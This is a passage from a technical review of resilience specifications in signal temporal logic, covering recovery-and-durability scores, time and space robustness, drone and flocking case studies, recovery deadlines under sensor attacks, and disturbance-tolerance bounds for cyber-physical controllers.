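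Other authors handle the end of the record differently. Maler and Ničković leave the signal undefined after the record ends and require an "until" to succeed before then. "Always" then only has to hold until the record ends, which gives the same verdicts in the table as repeating the last value. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, define "always for the next j steps" only where the record has at least j steps left. Chen and colleagues stop counting at the end of the record when they score an atom, so a return cut short by the end of the record counts as too brief.

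A monitor that measures margins can report an interval from the worst possible final score to the best. Suppose the car has returned and must stay in its lane for five readings, one second apart, of which the first two are |y| = 0.5 and 0.3. The score is the smallest margin below 0.8, so it can't end up above 0.3. With three readings to go and a sideways speed of up to 0.5 metres per second, the car could end up 1.8 metres from the centre, for a score of −1. The interval is therefore −1 to 0.3, and the car could still succeed or fail. Repeating the last value for the remaining readings would give only the best possible score, 0.3. If the next two readings are both 0.2, the fifth can't exceed 0.7. The interval then narrows to between 0.1 and 0.3, and the monitor can report success one reading early.

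*A Compositional Framework for Quantitative Online Monitoring over Continuous-time Signals* (Mamouras, Chattopadhyay and Wang) allows truth values that can represent this kind of uncertainty. Gaps in the middle of a record raise the same issue. *Online Monitoring of SpatioTemporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (Visconti et al., 2021) uses the example of nitrogen dioxide data from stations in Lombardy, where some measurements are missing.

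Anyone counting recoveries across many records has to decide how to treat the inconclusive ones. Extending each record by repeating its last value counts every return still in progress as a success. Leaving out the inconclusive cases can bias the count toward failures. With α = 3 and β = 5, a violation that begins four seconds before the end can count as a failure but never as a success, because a success takes at least five seconds to confirm. Counting only violations that begin at least α + β before the end avoids both biases, since each has a definite verdict.

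Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rule depends on earlier events rather than later ones, so it is hard to evaluate near the start of the record. If a vehicle cut in two seconds before the recording began, the car behind is exempt, but the monitor has no record of the cut-in.

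## Scoring how early a system recovers and how long it stays safe

A true-or-false verdict doesn't show how close the result was. If the deadline is three seconds, a car that returns to its lane after 3.1 seconds fails, and so does a car that takes a minute. An engineer tuning a steering controller needs to know how far the car missed the deadline. Researchers have therefore defined scores for STL formulas. Some are in metres, some are in seconds, and one, for the resilience atom, is a pair of times.

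### Margins in metres and margins in seconds

Ordinary STL robustness, also called space robustness, measures how far a signal's values could move before the formula's truth value might change. Fainekos and Pappas developed the idea for metric temporal logic, and Donzé and Maler extended it to STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010). The predicate |y| ≤ 0.8 scores 0.8 − |y|, which is 0.3 for a car half a metre from the centre of its lane. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "always" takes the smallest score in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. For φ₁ U φ₂, each candidate moment t′ gets the smallest of φ₂'s score at t′ and φ₁'s scores before t′, and the formula takes the largest of these values. The formula is true if its score is positive and false if it is negative. Das, Monir and colleagues prove in *Temporal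 Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) that, if the predicates' scores vary smoothly enough, the formula's score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in the signal. For the lane predicate the multiple is 1, so a score of 0.3 means that no position error below 0.3 metres can change the truth value.

Space robustness suits stabilisation, but it gives odd results for the atom. For example, with α = 3 and β = 5, a car might be 0.2 metres over the limit at seconds 0 and 1, then stay 0.3 metres inside it. Stabilisation scores 0.3, but the atom scores only 0.2 because "until" also counts the score of ¬φ before the return, which is the distance by which the car was over the limit. If the car had been one metre over, the atom would score 0.3, so the larger excursion gets the better score. Neither formula's score would change if the car returned a second later.

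Time robustness, which Donzé and Maler also defined, measures how far events could shift in time. A predicate's score is how long its current truth value will last, positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. Compound formulas combine these scores with the same minimum and maximum rules as before. A mirror-image version measures backwards from t. In *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) distinguish shifting the whole formula's truth value from shifting each predicate separately, and they show that separate shifts never allow a larger margin. In *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications*, Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) show that the direction of the shift also matters. They planned a route for an agent that had to visit one zone between steps 10 and 14 and another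 between steps 19 and 23. A plan optimised for early events could tolerate events 10 steps early but had no guaranteed tolerance for late ones. A plan optimised for both directions could tolerate shifts of 4 steps either way.

A single time margin is still a poor measure of recovery. Chen and colleagues point out that the forward time robustness of φ is 0 both when φ is true at one reading and false at the next, and when it is false at one reading and true at the next. The score therefore can't distinguish the start of a violation from its end. It also doesn't measure how long the recovery lasted. When a specification has several parts, one violation can determine the score for all of them. In an example from *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022), two signals get the same time robustness because of a shared violation, even though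 one of them completes an additional subtask.

### Two times for each recovery

Chen and colleagues score the atom R(α,β)(φ) at time t from two measurements:

- The recovery time is the wait from t until φ is true. It is 0 if φ is already true at t. If φ is never true again, it is the time left in the record.
- The duration is the time from that recovery until φ is next false. If φ doesn't fail again, it is the time left in the record after the recovery.

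The score is the recoverability-durability pair

(α − recovery time, duration − β).

The first number is how early the system recovered and the second is how far beyond β it stayed in order. The five drives from the earlier comparison of formulas, with α = 3 and β = 5, get these scores at second 0:

| Drive | Recovery time | Duration | Score | Atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt return | 2 | 14 | (1, 9) | true |
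| Flicker | 2 | 1 | (1, −4) | false |
| Overshoot | 1 | 1 | (2, −4) | false |
| Late exit | 0 | 6 | (3, 1) | true |
| Slow return | 5 | 11 | (−2, 6) | false |

Unless the end of the record cuts the duration short, the atom is true exactly when neither number is negative. The pair also distinguishes different kinds of failure. In the slow return, the car was two seconds late but then stayed in its lane, while in the overshoot it returned two seconds before the deadline and immediately left again. If the first number equals α, as in the late exit, φ was already true and no recovery was needed.

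### Ranking the pairs

To score larger formulas, Chen and colleagues need a rule for when one pair is better than another. The usual rule, Pareto dominance, ranks a pair higher if it is at least as good in both numbers and better in one. This rule can fail to rank a true atom above a false one. For example, it ranks neither (1, 1) nor (−2, 3) higher, although an atom that scores (1, 1) is true and an atom that scores (−2, 3) is false because the system recovered two time units late. If the two pairs tied, the score of "one atom or the other" would contain both, and it would not show whether the formula is true.

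Their ordering therefore compares signs before sizes. Each positive number counts as 1, each zero as 0 and each negative number as −1. The pair with the larger total wins, and Pareto dominance applies only when the totals are equal. The totals for (1, 1) and (−2, 3) are 2 and 0, so (1, 1) wins. The pairs (2, 5) and (3, 3) both total 2, and each has one larger number, so they tie.

Zeros produce some strange rankings. The pair (1, 1) ranks above (0, 100), although both are passes and many engineers would prefer the second, a recovery exactly on the deadline that lasts 100 seconds longer than required. Among failures, (−50, 1) ranks above (−1, 0), so a system that recovers 50 seconds late can outrank one that recovers one second late. Exact zeros are common when readings are a second apart.

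The operators follow the pattern of ordinary robustness, but they return sets because pairs can tie:

- "Not" reverses the sign of both numbers in every pair.
- "Or" pools the pairs of its two parts and keeps those that no other pair beats. "Eventually" does the same for all the moments in its interval.
- "And" pools the pairs and keeps those that beat no other pair. "Always" does the same for all the moments in its interval.

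If one atom scores (2, 5) and another scores (3, 3), both "or" and "and" return the set {(2, 5), (3, 3)}.

### One drive worked through

Suppose a car is outside its lane at seconds 0 to 3, inside at 4 to 11, outside at 12 and 13, inside at 14 to 17, and outside at 18, with α still 3 and β still 5. At second 0, the recovery time is 4 and the duration is 8, so the atom scores (3 − 4, 8 − 5) = (−1, 3). At second 12, the recovery time is 2 and the duration is 4, so it scores (1, −1). The scores at all readings up to second 13 are as follows.

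| Seconds | Car | Scores, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | outside | (−1, 3), (0, 3), (1, 3), (2, 3) |
| 4 to 11 | inside | (3, 3), (3, 2), (3, 1), (3, 0), (3, −1), (3, −2), (3, −3), (3, −4) |
| 12 and 13 | outside | (1, −1), (2, −1) |

For "always" over these 14 seconds, the lowest total of signs is 0, which leaves (−1, 3), (1, −1), (2, −1) and the four pairs from (3, −1) to (3, −4). The pairs (2, −1) and (3, −1) drop out because they beat (1, −1), and (3, −2) and (3, −3) drop out because they beat (3, −4). The score of "always R" is {(−1, 3), (1, −1), (3, −4)}. For "eventually", the highest total is 2, and (3, 3) beats every other pair with that total, so the score is {(3, 3)}.

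Two pairs in the "always" set describe real recoveries. After its first excursion, the car returned one second late and then stayed three seconds longer than required, which gives (−1, 3). After its second, it returned one second before the deadline but left one second too soon, which gives (1, −1). The third pair, (3, −4), does not describe a recovery. It comes from second 11, when the car was in its lane and about to leave. The guarded form repairs this flaw for true-or-false verdicts. An engineer can repair the score in the same way by pooling only the readings at which φ is false, which leaves {(−1, 3), (1, −1)}.

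### The theorem and its gap

Chen and colleagues prove that the scores are sound and complete with respect to the truth values of SRS formulas. Soundness means that a formula is true if its set contains a pair that beats (0, 0), and false if its set contains a pair that loses to (0, 0). Completeness means that the set of a true formula contains a pair that beats or ties with (0, 0), and the set of a false formula contains a pair that loses to or ties with (0, 0).

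The theorem does not determine whether a formula is true when its score ties with (0, 0). Any pair with one positive and one negative number ties in this way, because its total is 0 and neither pair dominates the other. For example, an atom that scores (1, −1) is false and its negation, which scores (−1, 1), is true, but the theorem does not settle either case. The summary in the paper's introduction, that a formula is true essentially when some pair has two positive numbers, is too strong for the same reason.

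If a formula is built from atoms without "not", and no atom scores (0, 0), a total of 1 or 2 means the formula is true and anything lower means it is false. This is because a false atom has at least one negative number, so its total is 0 or less. A true atom has no negative number, so its total is 1 or 2 unless it scores (0, 0). "And", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" all preserve this division. The "always" formula for the drive above meets both conditions, so its total of 0 means it is false.

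The SRS version of the guarded form allows R(0,1)(φ) as an alternative to R(α,β)(φ). At the last good reading before a violation, these atoms score (0, 0) and (α, 1 − β). The two pairs tie, so "or" keeps both, and "always" then gives the whole drive a total of 0 or less. A car that recovers promptly from every violation would therefore get a score that doesn't show that it passed.

### A delivery drone

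Chen and colleagues tried the score on the delivery drone's 130-second flight, with α and β both set to 4 seconds. The drone must keep to its height and clearance limits. It must also hover within a metre of the first rooftop drop point for one second, starting within 43 seconds of take-off, and within a metre of the second for three seconds, starting within 65 seconds. The team scored each requirement twice, once with its temporal operators inside the atom and once with them outside.

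| Requirement | Operators inside | Operators outside |
|---|---|---|
| Height | (4, 126) | (4, −4) |
| First delivery | (0.1, 45.5) | (3.95, −3.5), (4, −3.55) |
| Second delivery | (−0.2, 65.05) | (3.95, −1.35), (4, −1.4), (−0.2, 3.05) |
| Clearance | (−73.3, 48.7) | (−0.25, 5.8), (4, −4) |

The drone never broke the height limit, but its height score is (4, −4), which fails, because of the last instant of the record. The recovery time there is 0, so the first number is 4 − 0 = 4. No record remains after that instant, so the duration is also 0 and the second number is 0 − 4 = −4. If "always" stopped at second 126, four seconds before the end, the worst height score would be (4, 0), which passes.

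The same end effect produces the pair (4, −4) in the clearance row. Stopping earlier would not remove the effect, because the drone was still clear of the building one reading, or 0.05 seconds, before the violation at 8.4 seconds. That reading scores (4, −3.95), and the table omits it only because (4, −4) is worse. The informative pair is (−0.25, 5.8), which comes from the slowest recovery, after which the drone stayed clear of the building for 9.8 seconds.

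For the deliveries, a "recovery time" measured with the operators inside the atom is how late the delivery was. For the second delivery, "a three-second hover begins within 65 seconds" was false at take-off and became true at 4.2 seconds, when the 65-second window first reached the start of the hover at 69.2 seconds. That delivery was therefore 4.2 seconds late, slightly more than the four seconds that α allowed, while the first was within the limit at 3.9 seconds late.

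With the operators outside, the scores show why the second delivery was late. From the pairs and the times at which they occur, we can work out that the drone reached the drop point on time, at 61.55 seconds, but drifted away too soon, after 2.65 seconds. This visit gives the pair (3.95, −1.35). The drone came back late, at 69.2 seconds, but stayed long enough, for about seven seconds, which gives (−0.2, 3.05). A single number would have to blend these pairs or discard one, although a designer would look for overshoot in the controller in the first case and for a slow approach in the second.

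Chen and colleagues describe the negative margins with the operators outside as relatively small and the mission as resilient overall. The drone missed its deadlines by 0.2 and 0.25 seconds, so that description is reasonable, but both misses are still failures under the chosen bounds.

### A disturbed flock

Their second study simulates 30 agents that follow Craig Reynolds's flocking rules: avoid crowding, head for the neighbours' average position and match their direction. The run lasts 500 seconds, with ten readings per second. The simulation displaces 20 randomly chosen agents by up to 20 metres in random directions between seconds 100 and 150, 250 and 300, and 400 and 450. The agents count as a flock when a cost based on the distances between them is at most 500 and they form a single connected group, where agents less than 25 metres apart are linked. Each of these two conditions must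 always hold again within 60 seconds, and α and β are both 30 seconds.

With the temporal operators inside the atom, the scores are (−239.4, 200.6) for the cost and (−239.3, 200.7) for connectedness. The requirement looks ahead over the whole run, so it could become true only once the worst gap had passed, about 269 seconds in. With the operators outside, connectedness scores {(−42.7, 17.2), (30, −30)} and the cost scores

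{(−42.1, 17.8), (−19, 13.4), (−21.8, 15.3), (30, −30)}.

The pair (30, −30) again comes from the end of the record. The other three pairs belong to seconds 130.4, 280.4 and 402.9, one in each disturbance, and show that the flock re-formed at seconds 202.5, 329.4 and 454.7. It missed the 30-second deadline by 19 to 42 seconds each time. However, the 30 seconds started while the simulation was still scattering the agents. Counted from the end of each disturbance, the recoveries took 52.5, 29.4 and 4.7 seconds, and two of them would have met the deadline.

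Two of the durability margins reflect the schedule of the experiment more than the stability of the flock. The first recovery ended at second 250.3, just after the next disturbance began, and the third lasted until the record ended. Chen and colleagues conclude that the flocking model is resilient to repeated random disturbances. The flock did re-form after all three, but the run doesn't show recovery within the bounds they set.

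### The cost of computing the score

The score is more expensive to compute than a verdict. For a record with n readings, Chen and colleagues bound the work by a constant times

m·n^(2l+1) + n^(4L),

where m is the number of atoms, l is the deepest nesting of "until" inside an atom, and L is the deepest nesting in the whole formula. ("Always" and "eventually" count as forms of "until".) The flock's requirement nests two operators and its record has 5,000 steps, so the second term alone is about 4 × 10²⁹. The actual computation took less than five minutes on a laptop processor, and the drone's formulas took between 8 and 27 seconds each.

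Much of even this computation seems avoidable. Once a program has determined when φ is true, a single backward pass over the record gives, for every moment, the time until the next true reading and the time until the next false one. An atom's score requires only these two times. The pooled sets can be large in principle, but none in the two studies has more than four pairs.

### Distance in place of time

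The same construction works for distance. *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the signal with a map of locations joined by links of known length. If φ is false at a location, it must be true at another within distance d₁, and a route of length at least d₂ must continue from there through locations where φ is true. The paper calls this second requirement persistency. The score is (d₁ − distance to recovery, length of that route − d₂). The ordering and the theorem are the same as before, and the theorem has the same gap.

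The paper's introductory example is a solar-powered rover that can recharge only where sunlight supplies at least one kilowatt. It starts where it can't recharge, with enough charge for 9 kilometres. One charging site is 7 kilometres away, at the start of a 17-kilometre route through other charging sites. Another is 8 kilometres away, at the start of a 27-kilometre route. With d₁ = 9 and d₂ = 12, the scores are (9 − 7, 17 − 12) = (2, 5) and (9 − 8, 27 − 12) = (1, 15). A single spatial atom can have several pairs because a map offers several routes, whereas an atom in time always has one pair because a recorded signal has only one future.

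The rover can choose its route, so one good route is enough. Zhang and colleagues score the atom on this basis and leave for future work the version that covers every onward route. The existing score would be too high for a system that can't choose its route, such as a vehicle that has to follow diversions.

Like "always", its spatial counterpart "everywhere" can take its score from a point where nothing needs recovery. Zhang and colleagues require every location within 5 kilometres of the rover's start to satisfy the atom, and the resulting score is (9, −12). That pair comes from a location that is itself a charging site, and so needs no recovery, but has no charging site next to it.

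One example is a network of ten microgrids, small power systems that can share electricity, where φ means that local supply meets demand. The bounds were d₁ = 1,000 and d₂ = 2,000. Microgrid 4 met its own demand and scored (1000, 5175.97). Microgrid 1 fell short, and the nearest one with enough supply was 1,349.47 away, so it scored (−349.47, 6555.60). Microgrid 1's good route passes through microgrid 9 twice, which the method permits as long as no link repeats. A loop through a small area can therefore produce a large persistency margin, even if power isn't available far away.

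A stricter condition also required every microgrid within a distance of 1,000 to have enough supply. Microgrid 4 then scored (−1106.47, 3068.79), because its own neighbourhood didn't meet the condition and the nearest one that did was 2,106.47 away.

The other case study uses the locations of bike-sharing stations in Melbourne. Zhang and colleagues marked a random half of them as empty and linked stations up to 800 metres apart. Most stations met the requirement that a user could find a bike within 1,000 metres and then pass stocked stations for at least 2,000 metres. From station 24, a user would walk 743.85 metres to find a bike and could then pass stocked stations for 5,919.27 metres, for a score of (256.15, 3919.27). Because the empty stations were chosen at random, the result demonstrates the calculation but provides little evidence about the service in Melbourne.

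Each formula in these studies took less than three seconds to score, but scoring could take much longer on larger maps. Finding the nearest recovery is a standard shortest-path problem. Finding the longest good route, however, can require trying every route that doesn't reuse a link, and the number of such routes can grow exponentially with the number of links.

### Choosing between tied pairs

The method does not rank the rover's scores of (2, 5) and (1, 15) against each other. An operator who doubts the battery gauge would take the nearer site and keep two kilometres in reserve, while one who wants to explore would accept a reserve of one. Chen and colleagues keep both kinds of pair to avoid assuming which number matters more. A person can weigh the options, but a controller that optimises the pair, as in Chen and colleagues' later work, may find several tied plans and must carry out one.

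The sets also don't record how often each pair occurred. One late recovery and fifty equally late ones produce the same set, so anyone who cares about frequency has to count the recoveries separately. Each pair measures only time, so a car 10 centimetres over the line for two seconds gets the same score as one in the oncoming lane for two seconds. An engineer would have to report the largest excursion in metres as well.

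Each of these scores describes a single trajectory, so none of them gives the size of the disturbance that the system could have withstood. Das and colleagues define this "resilience" as the largest ε such that the system satisfies its formula under every disturbance that never exceeds ε. Consider a quantity x that starts at 2, follows dx/dt = −x + d, where d is the disturbance, and must fall to 1 within one time unit. Without any disturbance, it reaches 1 after 0.69 units, 0.31 before the deadline. The worst disturbance pushes upwards at full strength ε throughout, which gives x = 2/e + ε(1 − 1/e) at the deadline, so the system still succeeds if ε is at most about 0.42. We can read the margin of 0.31 from a recording, but we need the equation to calculate the tolerance of 0.42. For larger systems, Das and colleagues compute a lower bound on ε from a model, and they have tried this on a motor,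 a heating problem and a vehicle avoiding a collision.

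## Choosing the deadline and the disturbances it must cover

The resilience atom limits how long a system stays outside φ, but not how far outside it goes. Suppose a gust pushes a car sideways at 1.5 metres per second into a barrier 1.5 metres beyond the lane edge. If the car bounces back into its lane after 2.5 seconds and stays there, it meets a three-second deadline, so R(3,5)(φ) is true even though the car crashed.

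### From time to harm to a deadline

A designer can choose the recovery deadline α by working out how long a violation takes to cause harm. If a car drifts out of its lane at 0.5 metres per second and the barrier is 1.5 metres away, it hits the barrier after 3 seconds, so α should be no more than 3 seconds. If the car needs 0.5 seconds to detect that it has left the lane, at most 2.5 seconds remain for the correction.

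This calculation gives the time by which the car must stop drifting, whereas α is the time by which it must be back. A car that stops drifting after two seconds, one metre out, will not hit the barrier even if it takes ten more seconds to return. A three-second deadline is therefore stricter than necessary to avoid the barrier, provided that the car never moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second. At that speed, the car can go at most 0.75 metres over the edge and still return within three seconds. The gust pushed the car sideways faster than this, so the deadline did not protect it from the barrier.

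The repair is to add a hard limit, like the one in Maler and Ničković's circuit requirement. The lane condition φ is |y| ≤ 0.8, so the car touches the barrier when |y| = 2.3. A limit of 2.2 leaves ten centimetres to spare:

G( |y| ≤ 2.2 ∧ (|y| > 0.8 → R(3,5)(|y| ≤ 0.8)) ).

The second half is the guarded form of the recovery requirement. The hard limit already rules out hitting the barrier, so the designer can base α on something else, such as how soon another vehicle might arrive alongside. If a model has only the states "working" and "failed", there is no distance to limit, and the designer must rely on the deadline alone.

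### When the clock starts

Car makers already use a time to harm. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and the vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that time. The interval starts at the fault, whereas α starts when φ becomes false. Suppose the steering fails while the car is in the middle of its lane, and the car drifts at 0.5 metres per second. It leaves the lane after 1.6 seconds and hits the barrier 3 seconds after that.

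| Interval, ending at the barrier | Starts when | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant time interval | the steering fails | 4.6 s |
| Upper limit for α | the car leaves its lane | 3 s |
| Time left for the correction | the car detects that it has left | 2.5 s |

Setting α to 4.6 seconds in a formula would allow the car to reach the barrier. The longer interval is still useful because a self-test of the steering could detect the fault before the car leaves its lane.

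The end of a fault tolerant time interval is harder to determine than its start. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can definitively record when a fault occurred, but deciding when the hazardous event begins takes subjective judgement. In the paper's example, the interval shrinks from 4.6 seconds to 1.6 if they count leaving the lane as hazardous. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says the standard requires engineers to divide the interval appropriately but gives very little guidance on how.

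### Computing a deadline during an attack

A fixed α has to suit the worst case, but the time to harm depends on where the system is and how it is moving. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, compute a new deadline each time a detector reports that someone is feeding a controller false sensor readings. They assume that the detector also estimates when the attack began. The calculation has three steps:

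1. Take the last state recorded before the attack, which is the most recent one the system can trust.
2. Run a linear model of the system forward from that state, using the control inputs that the controller actually sent. The model is slightly wrong at every step, so the result is a set of possible present states.
3. Keep running the model forward until the set first touches the unsafe region. The deadline is the step before that.

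The third step needs control inputs that don't exist yet. Zhang and colleagues fill them in with zeros or with the current input, and they let the user take the later of the two deadlines, so the deadline is not a worst case. This is less dangerous because the recovery planner separately requires every state on the way back to be safe. The planner also restricts its targets to states in which some constant input could hold the system. The plan thus combines a hard limit with a deadline and ends where φ could last, but it sets no durability bound β.

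In one of their simulations, a vehicle steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. The speed difference should be 1 and must stay between −2.75 and 2.75, limits they tighten to ±2.7 in the calculation to allow for errors. The controller acts every 20 milliseconds. An attack begins at second 4, and the detector reports it at second 5.6. When the attacker delayed the readings by one second, the speed difference had reached 2.31 by the time of detection, and the computed deadline was 4 steps, or 80 milliseconds. The deadline was 60 milliseconds when the attacker altered the readings and 100 milliseconds when the attacker replayed old ones. The program found each deadline and a recovery plan in less than a millisecond, and the vehicle recovered in time in all three cases.

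Zhang and colleagues chose the 1.6-second detection delay for the test, but it shows how little time detection can leave for recovery. Detection took up about 95% of the time between the start of the attack and the deadline. Shortening it by a tenth of a second would have at least doubled the time available for recovery.

The method can also fail to find a plan. If the system is already next to the unsafe region, the deadline is the present moment and recovery is impossible. Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, in *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), point out that the deadline may also come too early, because the calculated sets are larger than the sets of states the system can really reach. A planner that must meet this deadline may then find no solution, even when a slightly later recovery would have been safe. Gaussian noise makes this worse because it has no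 maximum size, so a strict worst case would leave no time at all. Their method therefore drops the calculated deadline and steers the system to its target as fast as possible, with the highest achievable probability of arriving.

### Brief failures in control computers

A recovery deadline can also reduce the hardware a system needs. Engineers traditionally protect a control system from computer crashes by running enough copies of each task that a fault never affects the output. *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) proposed bounded-time recovery for systems that can tolerate a short outage in an emergency. *Bounded-time recovery for distributed real-time systems* (Gandhi, Roth and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to crashes. Its system detects a fault while running and moves the affected tasks to working computers. The system's outputs may be wrong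 until the move is complete.

*REBOUND*, a later system from the same group, extends this to attacks and to faults other than crashes. In a simulation based on the network of a Volvo XC90, an attack disrupted the cruise control for only tens of milliseconds. A car drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second moves 2.5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so an outage that short would hardly matter.

Here φ is "the outputs are correct", and the deadline for restoring them has to fit within the physical system's deadline. If the lane-keeping computer crashes just as the car leaves its lane and a replacement takes 0.3 seconds to start, detection and correction have to share the remaining 2.7 seconds. A bound on the computer's recovery time therefore can't show that the car is safe until we know the car's time to harm.

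### Resilience as the largest tolerable disturbance

So far, "resilience" has mostly meant returning to φ in time. Saoud and colleagues, like Das and colleagues, use the word for the largest disturbance ε under which a system still meets its requirement. If the system fails even without a disturbance, its resilience is 0.

One of their examples has two quantities, x₁ and x₂, which change at each step according to

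new x₁ = 0.1x₁ − x₂ + d₁ and new x₂ = −0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + d₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are disturbances between −ε and ε. Starting from (−4, 6), both quantities must lie between −3.5 and 2.5 after exactly three steps. We can find the resilience by hand.

Without disturbances, the state moves from (−4, 6) to (−6.4, 0.8), then to (−1.44, 3.04), and finally to (−3.184, 0.112). The tightest constraint is the lower limit on the final x₁, which x₁ clears by 0.316. A disturbance at the third step can lower the final x₁ by ε. A disturbance at the second step passes through the equations once more and can lower it by 0.1ε + ε = 1.1ε. A disturbance at the first step passes through them twice more and can lower it by 0.61ε. The worst combination lowers x₁ by 2.71ε, so the system succeeds as long as 2.71ε ≤ 0.316. The resilience is therefore 0.316/2.71, or 0.1166, which matches the published value.

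A recovery deadline is harder to handle than an exact time, because "by step 3" means "at step 1, 2 or 3" and different disturbances may lead to recovery at different steps. Saoud and colleagues illustrate this with two target boxes that share an edge. The undisturbed state lands on that edge, so the tolerance is 0 for reaching either box alone but 0.5 for reaching one or the other. Computing the tolerance for each step separately and taking the largest can therefore greatly underestimate the tolerance for a deadline.

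Approximations can also lower the computed resilience. For a cruise-control problem with nonlinear equations, Saoud and colleagues obtained 0.0042 from a linear approximation and 0.0121 from a solver that used the equations directly. An engineer who compares two designs by their resilience should compute both values by the same method.

### A continuous-time bound that fails a check

Das and colleagues extend this definition to continuous time and STL. One of their examples combines a deadline, a duration, hard limits and a disturbance bound. The system is

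dx₁/dt = −0.5x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1x₁² + d₁,

dx₂/dt = 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₂² + d₂,

and it starts at (0.4, 0.4). Within 7 seconds it must enter a small square, in which both quantities lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and then stay there for 5 seconds. This is the stabilisation pattern with α = 7 and β = 5. The system must also stay inside a larger square and outside a forbidden box for 12 seconds. Das and colleagues report that it tolerates any disturbance up to 0.0396.

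That figure is too high. Without disturbances, the state spirals towards the centre, turning at 2 radians per second, and its distance r from the centre shrinks at a rate of 0.5r per second. Suppose the disturbance has size ε and rotates at the same speed, so that it always pushes outwards. The two effects balance when 0.5r = ε, so the state approaches a circle of radius 2ε from outside. For ε = 0.0396, the radius is 0.079. The corners of the target square are only 0.071 from the centre, so the state never enters the square. The squared terms are too small near the centre to change this. By the same argument, the true tolerance is at most about 0.025, the value at which the circle just fits inside the square.

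The method misses this disturbance because it tests only a family of curves around the undisturbed trajectory, each generated by a constant disturbance. All of these curves might reach a target that a varying disturbance could keep the system from reaching. Das and colleagues also simulated 1,000 trajectories with random disturbances, but a random disturbance is unlikely to stay synchronized with the system's rotation.

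### Controllers that tolerate more, and what tolerance costs

In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) choose the controller as well, looking for the one that tolerates the largest disturbance. In one example, a robot must be in one region at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6, while staying inside a larger area. The best linear controller they found tolerates disturbances up to 0.0686. For linear systems like this one, the tolerance covers every sequence of disturbances up to that size.

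For nonlinear systems, the tolerance can be computed from randomly sampled disturbance sequences, but this supports a weaker claim. In one example, a cruise controller had to reach a set combination of speed and following distance after three steps and another after four. With 10 samples, the computed tolerance was 0.039, but the guaranteed upper limit on the probability that a new sequence would violate the requirement was 85%, too high to be useful. With 500 samples, the tolerance fell to 0.0305 and the limit to 4.6%, at 99% confidence. The limit applies only to disturbances drawn in the same way as the samples, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the worst sequence.

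A controller may meet its requirement under a disturbance but use up its battery. Das, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure the extra energy needed to handle the disturbance. They first find the least energy, defined as the sum of the squared control inputs, that satisfies the requirement without a disturbance. Then they tighten every limit by the most that the disturbance could shift the state and find the least energy again. They call the increase "energetic resilience", although a larger value is worse.

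In a fighter-jet model with disturbances up to 0.1, keeping the jet's rotation rates within limits for six steps added 1.787 to the energy required. Bringing them within the same limits at step 5 added only 0.048, because earlier deviations did not matter. A durability bound also requires staying within limits over a period, so lengthening β may take much more energy than a designer would guess from the return alone. These calculations fix all the inputs in advance, and a controller that responds to measurements might need less energy.

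### Stating both together

Ait Si and colleagues rightly object that most work on resilience as restoration doesn't directly quantify how much disturbance a system can handle. No controller can return a car to its lane within three seconds of every possible collision, so a design can't guarantee recovery within three seconds unless the guarantee specifies which disturbances it covers. Knowing how much disturbance each controller can tolerate also lets an engineer compare two controllers before either has failed.

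However, a tolerance gives no information about larger disturbances. In another example from Das and colleagues' continuous-time work, an autonomous car must stay at least 3 metres from a fire truck at a junction. The computed tolerance is a disturbance of 2.0871 metres per second to the car's speed, and the vehicles collided in a simulation with a disturbance of 3 metres per second. A car that would come slightly too close and then move away could have the same tolerance. A recovery deadline can separate the two cases, and a monitor can check it from a log even when the disturbance is unknown. This matters most for attacks, since an attacker has no reason to stay within the designer's bound.

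Clark and Zonouz (2019), in *Cyber-physical resilience*, define a resilient system as one that both keeps its most important functions during an intrusion and restores normal operation in a timely manner afterwards. Their measure of recovery applies only if the system discovers the attack within a fixed time, and it includes the cost of recovering.

For the car, we can combine the two by placing a description of the disturbances in front of the formula. Suppose the steering pulls the car back towards the centre of its lane and a gust adds a sideways speed d, so that

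dy/dt = −y + d,

with y in metres and time in seconds. A steady gust of d metres per second pushes the car towards an offset of d metres. Up to 0.8, the car never leaves its lane. A slightly stronger gust that never stops pushes it out and keeps it out. The tolerance is therefore 0.8 for "always in the lane" and also 0.8 for the recovery requirement. If the disturbances have a maximum size but can last forever, permission to leave the lane and come back gains the designer nothing here.

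A limit on duration changes this. If a steady gust lasts T seconds and pushes a centred car out of its lane, the car is outside for

ln( (e^T − 1)(d − 0.8)/0.8 )

seconds. For d = 2.2 and T = 2.5, this is 2.97 seconds, just within the deadline. The car gets 2.02 metres from the centre, inside the hard limit of 2.2, and returns to its lane 0.93 seconds after the gust stops. Six seconds of calm are then enough for it to stay in the lane for five. The combined specification is:

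For every series of steady gusts of at most 2.2 metres per second, each lasting at most 2.5 seconds and followed by at least 6 seconds of calm, the formula G( |y| ≤ 2.2 ∧ (|y| > 0.8 → R(3,5)(|y| ≤ 0.8)) ) holds.

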